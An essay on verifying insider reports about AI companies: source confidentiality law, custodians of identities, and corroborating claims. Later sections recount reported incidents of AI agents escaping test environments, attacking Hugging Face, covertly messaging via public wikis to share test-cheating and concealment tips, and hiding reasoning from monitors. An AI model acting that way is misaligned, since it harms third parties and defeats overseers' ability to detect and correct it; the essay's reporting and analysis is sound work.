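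Newton promised to try to keep the poster anonymous but said he needed to verify their identity. The poster sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred, and the next morning an 18-page "confidential" technical paper full of charts and formulas. The paper fooled Newton at first. He became suspicious when the poster pressed him about when he would publish and could not suggest a colleague for him to talk to. Google's image generator leaves a hidden watermark in its pictures, so Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini model, which reported that Google AI had made or edited most or all of it. He then asked for the poster's name and LinkedIn profile. The poster said goodbye and later deleted the Signal account.

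A former engineer at a ride-sharing company also found mistakes in the paper. He told Newton that real companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, and that they do not put sinister plans in writing. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) reports that *The Verge*, a technology news site, received a similar badge. Jones's *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that some other outlets were less careful and gave credibility to the allegations before journalists debunked them.

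Newton points out that such a detailed document would once have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to forge. Anyone can now produce one in minutes, so proof of identity matters more to a journalist, since a job at a company is still harder to fake than a report about it. Newton had good reason to stop because the refusal to give a name came after a fake badge. On its own, the refusal would have been weak evidence of fraud, because a frightened employee of an AI company might have refused just as an impostor would.

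### When editors and owners override the reporter

In 1982, Dan Cohen worked on a Republican's campaign for governor of Minnesota. Shortly before the election, he offered reporters court records showing that the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor had a 1970 petty theft conviction, which a court later set aside. Reporters at the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* and the St Paul *Pioneer Press* promised him confidentiality. Their editors decided that a last-minute attack by a rival campaign was itself news, and both papers named him over the reporters' objections. His employer, an advertising agency, fired him the same day.

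Cohen sued, and in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press, did not shield the papers from his claim. It allowed him to rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce a promise when someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Minnesota's highest court later upheld an award of $200,000. The decision gives newsrooms a financial reason to keep promises, but damages paid ten years later cannot restore a source's anonymity. The editors had also asked about Cohen's motive, as the custody rule requires, and then found it more interesting than his information. An employee who reports an AI company while negotiating a job with its competitor runs the same risk that editors will find the motive more interesting than the report.

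The next failure happened because a publisher, Time Inc., owned its reporter's notes. Matthew Cooper of *Time* magazine had promised confidentiality to a source who discussed Valerie Plame, a CIA officer whose identity had leaked to the press. A special prosecutor demanded his evidence. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2005, Time Inc. handed over Cooper's notes and emails against his wishes. Its editor-in-chief, Norman Pearlstine, argued that journalists were not above the law. The files showed that the source was Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush. In the same investigation, Judith Miller of the *New York Times* refused to testify, with her paper's support, and spent 85 days in jail.

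Cooper could decide whether to go to jail, but his employer controlled the emails on its computers. A source who trusts a reporter is therefore also trusting whoever owns the reporter's files.

### What American law protects

Reporters have less legal protection than many sources assume. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held by five to four that the First Amendment gives reporters no right to refuse to answer a grand jury's questions about a crime. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined the majority, wrote separately that courts should weigh press freedom against the need for testimony in each case. Many lower courts relied on his opinion to give reporters a limited right to refuse to testify.

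The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states, applies a three-part test to a demand for a reporter's information. Judges ask whether the information is relevant, whether the government could get it another way and whether there is a compelling interest in it. The test does not always protect a source. In 2013 the court refused to let a reporter use reporter's privilege to avoid testifying in a leak prosecution, because his testimony was central to the case.

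Most states also have shield laws, which limit when a court can force journalists to name a source. These laws vary in whom they cover and how much protection they give. They do not bind federal grand juries, and Congress has never passed a federal equivalent. California's law matters here because several frontier developers have their headquarters there. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple tried to find out who had leaked plans for an unreleased product to two websites by seeking one publisher's emails from his email provider. A California appeals court blocked the demand, holding that the shield law protected the publishers as journalists and that federal privacy law barred the provider from giving the emails to a private litigant. A frontier developer trying to identify a leaker through a California court would face the same obstacles, but a federal prosecutor would not.

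Federal prosecutors have had more freedom to seek journalists' records since 2 May 2025, when the Justice Department replaced its 2022 rules with a modified version of its 2014 policy. The 2022 rules generally prohibited prosecutors from using subpoenas and similar powers to obtain journalists' newsgathering records, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Changes Policy To Authorize Compulsory Process For Reporters' Records* (2025). Under the Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025), prosecutors normally need the Attorney General's permission to subpoena a reporter or to seek the reporter's records from a phone or internet company. They should first try other ways to get the information and negotiate with the journalist, and any demand should be narrow. The journalist should receive notice beforehand, but the Attorney General can delay notice that would seriously threaten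 the investigation, national security or someone's life.

The Attorney General can now authorise such demands to investigate leaks of classified or national defence information, once the head of the agency concerned certifies that the leak was harmful and the information was properly classified. The policy also covers other criminal investigations, which could include the theft of trade secrets from an AI company. The Attorney General both oversees the investigation and decides whether to allow the demand, so the policy gives a source little protection if the government badly wants the name.

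Eight months later, on 14 January 2026, the FBI went further than a subpoena and searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covers the Trump administration's changes to the federal government. The bureau was investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor whom prosecutors accuse of giving her classified material. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), the Justice Department had never before searched a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation.

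The agents took Natanson's phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a recording device and an exercise watch. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) describes how the magistrate judge, William Porter, had rejected earlier versions of the warrant as too broad and approved one that covered only records relating to Perez-Lugones. But the devices held far more. Over the previous year Natanson had used information from more than 1,200 confidential sources at over 120 federal agencies and subagencies, and the government did not dispute that her files probably contained information about colleagues' sources too. As a precaution, she and Perez-Lugones had allegedly used Signal and set their messages to disappear after a day, but the judge had counted this among the grounds for approving the warrant.

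In February Porter ruled that the court itself would search the devices. The government had proposed that a "filter team" of officials separate from the prosecutors remove protected material first. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026) reports that Porter wrote this would leave "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's decision in May. He relied partly on the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally bars officials from searching for a journalist's working materials unless the journalist is a suspect or another exception applies. Prosecutors had not mentioned the Act when they asked for the warrant. Trenga also noted that more than a thousand documents were irrelevant to the case and perhaps only a handful were relevant.

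Investigators had held the devices for months before the ruling kept them from reading through the names of unrelated sources. Until then, someone else's alleged crime left anyone who had spoken to Natanson in confidence unsure whether investigators would see their name.

Investigators can also bypass the newsroom. In July 2026 the government subpoenaed three *New York Times* reporters about their sources for articles on the security of President Trump's new aircraft, and asked phone companies for call and text logs (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026). The subpoenas came two days after the first article (*Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge*, Michigan Public, 2026). The government withdrew them on 23 July after a federal judge criticised its legal work. *U.S. Withdraws Subpoenas Issued to New York Times Journalists* (Grynbaum and Bromwich, 2026) reports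 that the judge left the government free to try again if it followed the proper procedure.

In another leak investigation, a court ordered LinkedIn to give prosecutors 18 months of records of a group of journalists' contacts on the site. The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in that time. The Fourth Circuit ruled on 10 November 2026 that the order was far too broad because it would expose every confidential source they had contacted there. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press expects the opinion to become one of the most influential on the subject (*Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation*, 2026). But the judges refused to cancel the order and told the lower court to narrow it instead (Kunzelman, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*, 2026), so prosecutors may still identify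 the source they are looking for.

### Comparing possible custodians

A reporting channel for AI employees could give the source's name to someone other than a journalist. The law treats each kind of custodian differently, and the table describes the general position in the United States.

| Custodian | Whom it serves | Legal protection for the name | Who can compel or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
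| Journalist | The publication and its readers | Limited privilege in many federal courts, shield laws in most states, limits on searches | Editors and owners, grand juries and courts |
| Source's own lawyer | The source | Attorney–client privilege, which belongs to the source, and a professional duty of confidentiality | The source, or a court in limited circumstances |
| Company counsel | The company | Attorney–client privilege, which belongs to the company | Executives and the board, or a court in limited circumstances |
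| Regulator | The public, within the limits of its legal powers | Confidentiality laws in some fields, and a government privilege to protect informers | Senior officials, courts and sometimes legislators |
| Nonprofit | Its mission, as its board understands it | Usually none of its own | Its board, and any court that enforces a subpoena |

The source's own lawyer is the safest of the five. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential conversations in which a client seeks legal advice, and the lawyer cannot waive it without the client's consent. But the privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime, and it usually does not cover the client's name unless revealing the name would also reveal what the client said in confidence. A lawyer for someone secretly reporting an AI company has a good argument that this exception applies, but a court may disagree. Professional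 rules in most states also allow lawyers to break confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, which could matter if a client describes a dangerous model.

Investigators sometimes seize lawyers' files as well. In a 2019 case that Trenga used as a precedent, federal agents took records from a Baltimore law firm, fewer than 1% of which were relevant to the warrant. The Fourth Circuit would not let a government filter team sort the records and gave the task to a judge.

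Talking to company counsel is less private than it may feel. The conversation may well be privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers, and careful lawyers now warn employees at the start of an interview that they represent only the company. Executives can read the employee's account, give it to prosecutors or use it to defend the company, and the employee can't stop them.

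A newspaper's lawyer, like an AI company's, works for the organisation and not for the source, but the two organisations have different interests. The source is not accusing the newspaper, which needs future sources to trust it and, since *Cohen*, may have to pay damages if it names someone it promised to protect. Its lawyer usually asks who a source is to find out whether the story would survive a libel suit. An AI company's lawyer hears an accusation against the client. If the employee later sues over retaliation, that lawyer or a colleague may have to argue that the employee was unreliable, disloyal or dismissed for another reason. A newspaper's interests usually align with the source's at first, though they can change, as Cooper discovered.

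An honest company lawyer can still be useful. Lawyers for an organisation generally have to report serious legal violations to its senior management, and if necessary to the board, so a report to counsel may reach directors who would not otherwise hear of the problem. But the employee should expect the company to learn whatever the lawyer learns.

A regulator that knows a source's name can do things no other outside custodian can, such as interview the source under oath and demand the records the source describes. In some fields the law forbids officials to reveal the source's name. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, generally may not disclose information that could identify a whistleblower, and it accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer. Courts also recognise a privilege that lets the government withhold an informer's identity. The privilege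 belongs to the government, which can waive it, and courts set it aside when a defendant needs the name for a fair trial. An employee whose report involves classified work also has to consider that other parts of the same government prosecute leaks.

Nonprofits are often more sympathetic than regulators and know the subject better, but their sympathy doesn't protect a source legally. A company suing its critics can subpoena a nonprofit's emails much as it could any other witness's, and OpenAI has already sent subpoenas to nonprofits that criticised it. A nonprofit that publishes its own reporting may qualify for protection under some shield laws. If it employs lawyers, they can take the source on as a client, and privilege then covers their conversations. An employee's conversations with a technical adviser before a lawyer is involved may not be privileged. Confidentiality terms vary between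 AI reporting channels, but a privacy policy cannot create a privilege that the law does not recognise.

### The cost of another custodian

Cooke's editors knew too little about her source. In Cohen's case, the editors knew enough to overrule the reporters who had promised him confidentiality, and he lost his job as a result. A channel for AI reports has to weigh these two risks each time it decides whether to share a name, and a simple calculation with invented figures shows how the balance changes.

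Suppose a channel receives 100 fraudulent reports and 900 from genuine employees. Each custodian who learns the names catches half of the remaining frauds and has a 2% chance of exposing each genuine source not yet exposed. The first custodian catches 50 frauds and exposes 18 people. The second catches 25 more frauds and exposes about 18 more people. Only 12 or 13 frauds remain when a fourth custodian learns the names, so the fourth catches about 6 and exposes another 17 people. Each additional custodian catches half as many frauds as the one before but exposes almost as many genuine sources.

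Real custodians will vary more than this calculation assumes. A skilled editor might catch nearly every fraud, while a careless lawyer with an unencrypted laptop could expose every source at once. The harms also differ. A false report that leads a company to withdraw a useful model could cost a great deal, but an exposed employee may lose a career. The calculation also assumes that every custodian does some checking. A board member who hears the name and accepts a colleague's assurance that someone has verified it adds the full risk of exposure without helping to catch false reports.

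The case for adding a custodian is therefore strongest when going from one to two, if the second person has no stake in the story and checks the source directly. After that, a channel can often get another opinion without sharing the name. Under the *Times*' 2016 procedure, a top editor can question a story's sourcing without learning the source's identity, which a colleague knows. Newton showed the supposed Uber paper to an outside engineer, who could judge it without knowing who had sent it. An expert reviewing a report from an AI company could also assess the description of a failed test without knowing the source's name, although the details may point to the person who wrote it.

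The source's lawyer could also take over the identity check. The lawyer would inspect the client's employment contract and confirm in writing to the editor or nonprofit that the client worked on the relevant team. The recipient would have to trust the lawyer, but a lawyer who lied could lose their licence, a much greater penalty than an anonymous Reddit poster losing an account. This arrangement would probably have stopped the food-delivery hoax. It would not have caught Gilligan's mistake, because a lawyer who confirms a client's identity doesn't know how a reporter will later describe what the client said.

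Channels should also limit what each custodian keeps. A recipient can look at a badge or contract without copying it, and can store evidence about a model separately from anything that identifies the source. Routine deletion has to happen before a legal demand arrives, because destroying records to frustrate an investigation can be a crime. Deletion also leaves no notes for checking a disputed quotation, as Gilligan's case showed. A safer compromise is to keep an accurate record of what the source said, without the source's name.

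## Which claims about an AI company outsiders can check

A journalist may know who an employee is and what job they do, and still be unable to find out whether their report is true. Whether the report can be checked depends mostly on where the evidence is. If a company's AI breaks into another firm's computers, the victim can show its records to anyone. But outsiders can't see the result of a safety test that a model fails inside the company unless the company gives permission.

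Sorting individual claims is more useful than sorting whole reports, because a report often contains several claims, with the evidence for each in a different place. An employee might say that a model attacked an outside website, that managers knew within a day and that the next model will be worse. The website's records could confirm the attack but not the other two claims.

| Where the evidence is | Example of a claim | What a second source would be | Can a journalist or nonprofit reach it? |
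|---|---|---|---|
| Outside traces | The company's AI broke into another firm's systems | The victim's logs, public web pages, an internet host's records | Usually, if they know where to look and the owner agrees |
| Documents | Company rules allowed a chatbot to behave harmfully | The company's confirmation, or a copy from someone who received it separately | Only if someone leaks or publishes it, or a court case makes it public |
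| Events that many staff witnessed | Managers cut the time for safety tests | Colleagues or outside contractors who were there | Often, but the people they ask take a risk |
| Internal logs, test results and models | A model deceived its testers | The original log, or a repeat of the test by someone else | Rarely, unless the company lets them in |
| Judgements about future danger | An unreleased model is too dangerous to release | Nothing for the judgement itself, though test results can support the reasons for it | They can confirm who holds the view, but not whether it is right |

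### Traces outside the company

An outside trace is evidence of an event inside a company, held where the company cannot control it. Such traces have become more common because AI companies now train and test agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that gets onto the internet leaves records on computers that its developer does not own.

In late August 2026 a group of researchers called Nightingale went looking for such records. On DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone could edit, they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which had been using the site to share advice on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported the discovery for Reuters on 4 September, along with accounts from people they did not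 name. The article made four main claims:

- AI agents had used the wiki as a message board. The researchers had read the messages themselves.
- The agents belonged to OpenAI. The researchers inferred this from traces on the site, and two people familiar with the matter supported it.
- OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet. The same two people were the source for this.
- Some OpenAI investigators wanted to look at such activity more widely, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. Four people said so.

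The evidence connecting the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to the company, but anyone could have chosen those names. Public server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. This is the best clue, because a curious visitor with no control over the agents could not have switched them off.

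Reuters needed human sources to establish what OpenAI's executives knew, because none of this evidence could show it. A visit to the wiki proves that someone at the company had looked at it, but not that they had told anyone.

OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond properly to research it had not seen, since neither Reuters nor the researchers would share it before publication. The next day the company acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In the full statement, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the activity a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI thus confirmed that the agents were its own and implied that it had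 known about the incident and chosen not to announce it separately, but it did not say when it found out.

Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The arrival date would at least show that OpenAI knew about the incident by that day.

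The claim about resistance inside OpenAI is still in dispute. The company specifically denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but that denial did not address the resistance Reuters had also described from people other than lawyers. The evidence would be in internal messages and meetings, and legal privilege might keep some of it from being disclosed even in a court case.

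The claim also became stronger as other journalists repeated it. Nolan wrote that Reuters had quoted unnamed OpenAI employees who said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters had cited "people familiar with the matter", who may not all have been employees, and had described resistance to a wider investigation, not orders to stay silent. Anyone who treated Nolan's article as a second source would have counted the same people twice and attributed a more serious allegation to them than they had made.

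Other researchers soon found similar messages on other sites. In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed findings from six groups of investigators, all of which counted more than ten additional sites. One group counted 18, and Nightingale counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site. The six groups were also less independent than they seem, because many of them had searched for text or usernames that matched those on the German wiki. If the agents on that wiki had belonged to another company, all those matches would have led investigators to the wrong developer. OpenAI's acknowledgement made that mistake much less likely.

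Traces like these can prove that something happened, but not how often. Volunteers were still finding new sites when Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) appeared on 10 September, and Nightingale's chief executive, Sydney Von Arx, told Reuters that all the estimates were incomplete. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. Nobody could answer that question from the wiki pages, and the visits by OpenAI staff suggest that someone may have noticed at least some of the messages.

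After OpenAI dismissed safety researchers that autumn, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argued that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The wiki case is an exception, but researchers found the activity there without OpenAI's help only because the agents had written on public websites. Nolan's argument is much stronger for failures that never leave a company's own machines.

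### Documents

A document can show what a company wrote, but not always what it did. The 200-page Meta document described earlier was strong evidence that the company's rules allowed certain conversations with children. A reporter would also have needed chat records to find out how often such conversations took place.

The second source for a document has to show that the document is genuine. The best confirmation comes from the company itself, as it did in Meta's case. Otherwise, a reporter can look for someone who received the same document separately, or compare its details with events that outsiders can verify. A document's professional appearance should count for very little after the food-delivery hoax.

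Journalists and nonprofits cannot demand a company's internal documents, but they can sometimes read what others obtain. The law firm Steptoe points out that discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides in an American lawsuit, could include the messages that AI agents leave for each other. A victim of an attack who sues could therefore get records that a reporter cannot, although the court may keep them sealed.

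Members of Congress can also ask a company for information, but a letter does not compel it to answer. In August 2026 Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In a later letter, the office said OpenAI had still not revealed how many times its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. After the wiki activity became public, Casar's colleague Pat Ryan said that the two of them had asked OpenAI about similar incidents and that it had refused to answer.

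AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI said it had used such publications to report early signs of agents misusing the internet. A journalist who receives a confidential report should check these documents before calling anyone. A published test result can support an employee's account without involving another employee, though the company chose what to publish.

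### Events that many staff witnessed

Staff can be good sources for what happened at work, such as when an alarm went off, who attended a meeting or how long they had for a test. A reporter can ask several of them separately and compare the answers. In July 2026 Reuters used such accounts to report on what OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders could confirm the attack without an unnamed source. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had done it. Hugging Face could also reconstruct what had happened on its own systems. It recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents from its logs, according to Steptoe. This outside evidence was of high quality, but it did not show when OpenAI had realised what its agents were doing.

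Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited people familiar with the investigation, who said that at least a week had passed after the agent's first troubling behaviour before OpenAI understood its own role. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave some of the dates on the record, but said he could not say what had happened at OpenAI. His account could show that OpenAI had not told Hugging Face for several days, but not whether OpenAI had been unaware or had known and said nothing.

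OpenAI did little to settle the question at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when asked to describe them, so readers could not tell whether she was disputing the central claim or a minor date.

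OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. That account and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give enough dates to check most of the July story.

| What Reuters reported in July | Its sources | What OpenAI reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to leave its test environment around 9 July | Two unnamed people | Agents regained internet access on 8 July, having first gained it on 26 May |
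| The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July | Wolf | The attack was at its height on those days |
| The two companies first communicated about it around 20 July | Wolf and three unnamed people | OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data |
| Staff found signs of the escape in internal logs on 18 and 19 July | Two unnamed people | A security alert on 19 July started an investigation |
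| OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July | Two unnamed people | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| An agent had earlier left notes, apparently for later versions of itself | Three unnamed people | Agents had been leaving messages on an internal system since 12 May |

The central claim was right. Reuters had only two unnamed sources for the moment of discovery, and OpenAI's account agreed with them. The clearest discrepancy is the contact on 17 July, which may be one of the inaccuracies the spokeswoman had in mind. It does not weaken the main story, because the company wrote to the victim as a worried customer and so evidently had not said that it was the attacker.

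Reuters' July story understated the problem in one respect. OpenAI wrote that an internal team had seen the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. The story had said "at least a week", but the first warning came nearly two months before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

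OpenAI's confirmation is strong evidence of the delay, but much weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong. OpenAI chose what to include, and two outside research groups it invited examined only part of the period.

Other news coverage in July may not have independently confirmed Reuters' account. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeated that account and attributed it to Reuters, so it was not a second source. The *Wall Street Journal* did its own reporting and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, put the delay at roughly ten days. This does not contradict Reuters' figure of a week, because the *Journal* counted from the start of the attack to the day OpenAI told Hugging Face, while Reuters counted from the first sign of trouble to the earliest date on which OpenAI could have known. Readers cannot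 check whether the *Journal* and Reuters spoke to the same people.

Reuters also told its readers that it could not establish what had prompted OpenAI to search its logs, or whether earlier strange behaviour was connected to the attack. A month later, OpenAI said that the automatic alert of 19 July had prompted the search. A reporter who had guessed might have wrongly credited staff with starting it.

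The *Financial Times* relied on eight people for its April 2025 story that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. They compared the six months testers had to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023 with the less than a week some testers had to check o3, a new model.

Each tester knows their own deadline, so accounts from eight people can be strong evidence for a claim like this. A reporter would still need to ask which of them had worked on both models. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2024 could describe a rushed test of o3, but would know only from colleagues how long testing GPT-4 had taken.

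METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, provided more support a few days later when it wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. METR was the kind of second source a reporter should hope for, because it had first-hand knowledge and put its name to the statement. However, it could confirm only its own experience, not the schedules of OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. It did not deny that testers had less time. Together, the accounts show that OpenAI had shortened at least some of its testing, but not that the tests had become worse. Automated tests might find more problems in a week than people once found in a month. Someone would have to compare the results of both methods on the same model to find out, and OpenAI holds those results.

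### Internal logs, test results and models

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who signed the open letter that month, made a claim that depended on such records. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, using an early, unreleased version of GPT-4. He said Microsoft had done this without approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

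Kokotajlo was one source, and he gave his name, so readers could judge his position and motives. Outside the company, a user had also complained about a rude Bing chatbot on Microsoft's public support forum in November 2022. The complaint was good evidence that Microsoft had been testing a chatbot, but the user could not tell from a rude answer which model wrote it or whether a safety board had approved the model.

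A Microsoft spokesman initially disputed the claim, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that it had included results from an early version of GPT-4 in a small test, which the safety board had not reviewed in advance.

The company had run the test and held the records, and its first denial was as specific as the one from Sloan's lawyer in the Haldeman story. Unlike the lawyer's denial, it was wrong. The spokesman may have been honest but asked the wrong team about a small test from a year and a half earlier. A reporter who receives a denial should therefore ask how the company checked, just as they would ask an employee how they know. A denial based on the test's records is stronger evidence than one based on nobody remembering the test.

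If Microsoft had not rechecked, the public would have had only conflicting accounts from a former OpenAI employee and a Microsoft spokesman. The *New York Times* could have looked for a Microsoft engineer who had worked on the test. But the decisive evidence was the record of which model had answered users in India, and only Microsoft and perhaps OpenAI had it.

Even access to such records may not settle a claim if people disagree about what to count. Mills reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (September 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Unnamed sources described these as cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

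That definition is broad. By the sources' own account, it included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some incidents came from tests designed to make models misbehave. The incidents ranged from minor rule breaches to attacks on other organisations' websites, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies.

The number of tests also matters. Sources told Mills that Anthropic and other companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic published results in which its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs. It stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task any other way.

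The number of incidents depends on what counts as one, as a calculation with partly invented figures shows. Suppose a company runs one million such tests and the model tries to leave its environment in 1.5% of them, or 15,000 times. If one attempt in ten succeeds, there are 1,500 escapes, and if one escape in a hundred affects somebody outside the company, there are 15 cases of outside harm. An employee could truthfully tell a reporter that the company had 15,000, 1,500 or 15 incidents.

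A second source does not solve this problem. Two employees might both say there were "tens of thousands" of incidents when one is counting attempts and the other is counting a monitoring system's warnings, some of them false alarms. Two others might give very different figures and both be right. The reporter has to ask what counts as one incident, what period the figure covers, how many tests the company ran and how many incidents affected anyone outside it.

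Companies can also lower their count of security incidents by classifying some as something else. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had classed the wiki activity as a research matter rather than a security matter, so it had not handled it like the attack on Hugging Face. A truthful list of OpenAI's security incidents could have left out thousands of messages on other people's websites. OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that it was working on one.

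OpenAI told Mills that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause suggests the company took the problem seriously, but it does not confirm the count. The safest conclusion from the September article is that investigators at both companies had found much more unwanted behaviour than the public knew about. The article does not provide a basis for comparing the two companies with each other, or AI companies with any other industry.

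### Judgements about future danger

Mills's 24 November article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, but others were not convinced and said the companies should stop training new models.

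The companies did not deny these fears in the replies Axios published. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly.

The sources are good evidence that staff were seriously worried and disagreed about what to do. An employee who says "I think this model is too dangerous" has first-hand knowledge of that opinion. It is less certain how many colleagues shared it, because some sources were outside the two companies and those inside could report only on the colleagues they knew.

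Suppose the companies have 5,000 employees between them. Perhaps 20% of staff (1,000 people) would be afraid of the models if they were too dangerous to release, and perhaps 5% (250 people) would be afraid even if they were safe enough. A persistent reporter could find two dozen frightened employees in either case, so finding them is weak evidence that the models are too dangerous. A random survey would be more informative because it would estimate the share of staff who are afraid. Out of 100 employees surveyed, about 20 would express fear in the first case and about five in the second.

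Even a perfect survey of employees would measure only their opinions. If they had all seen the same misleading test, a thousand of them could make the same mistake. Employees also hear each other's arguments every day, and may have joined the company because they already shared its view of AI. Those who are worried have more reason to call a reporter than those who are not.

Dismissing the staff would be just as wrong, because they have used models that outsiders have never seen, and many of them study how such models fail. Part of what they told Axios also has public support. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the released ones, and an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The proof is strong evidence of the model's ability, but it does not support the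 more serious part of the warning, that the company cannot control the model.

A reporter can make more progress by asking each person what would change their mind. Someone who has made a prediction will often answer with a specific past event, which is easier to check. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a harmless explanation for the people monitoring them. An investigator with the right logs could confirm or reject this claim because it is about test results. If an employee says that executives ignored a recommendation to delay a release, other people at the meeting where it was discussed may remember it, and there may be minutes.

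Several employees also told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The reporter could ask which warnings those executives had received and what they did next. Anthropic said it had delayed the first main stage of training for a recent model to improve security. People who worked on the model could confirm the delay, but nobody can yet say what the model would have done without the delay.

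## Corroboration by investigators who are given access

A reporter who hears that a model failed a safety test needs a second person who saw the result. An investigator can examine the result directly if the company gives permission or a law requires it to open its records. This avoids the risk that several honest people are repeating the same mistake. But records are good evidence only if they are complete, and a company that opens its records voluntarily chooses which ones to open.

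### What an investigator needs

In July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR set out what outside researchers would need to investigate such an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts (records of what each agent did and how it reasoned), interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The terms of the investigation also matter, because a company can provide excellent records and still bar investigators from examining the most important question.

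| What the investigator needs | What it can confirm | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs and transcripts | What a model did, when and how often | The company may hand over an unrepresentative part, even by accident |
| The models | Whether the behaviour happens again in similar conditions | Nobody can tell a one-off from a habit |
| Staff interviews | Who knew about an event and what they decided | The investigator may misread the records or miss what nobody wrote down |
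| Freedom to set the scope | Whether an event was part of a pattern, and whether managers acted on warnings | The findings may be accurate but leave out the employee's main claim |
| Freedom to publish | That the company has not removed an unwelcome finding | Readers may never see the evidence, or even the conclusion |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

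Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds two requirements for the investigators. They need to understand how tests of AI models go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should also own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money.

### Six days at OpenAI

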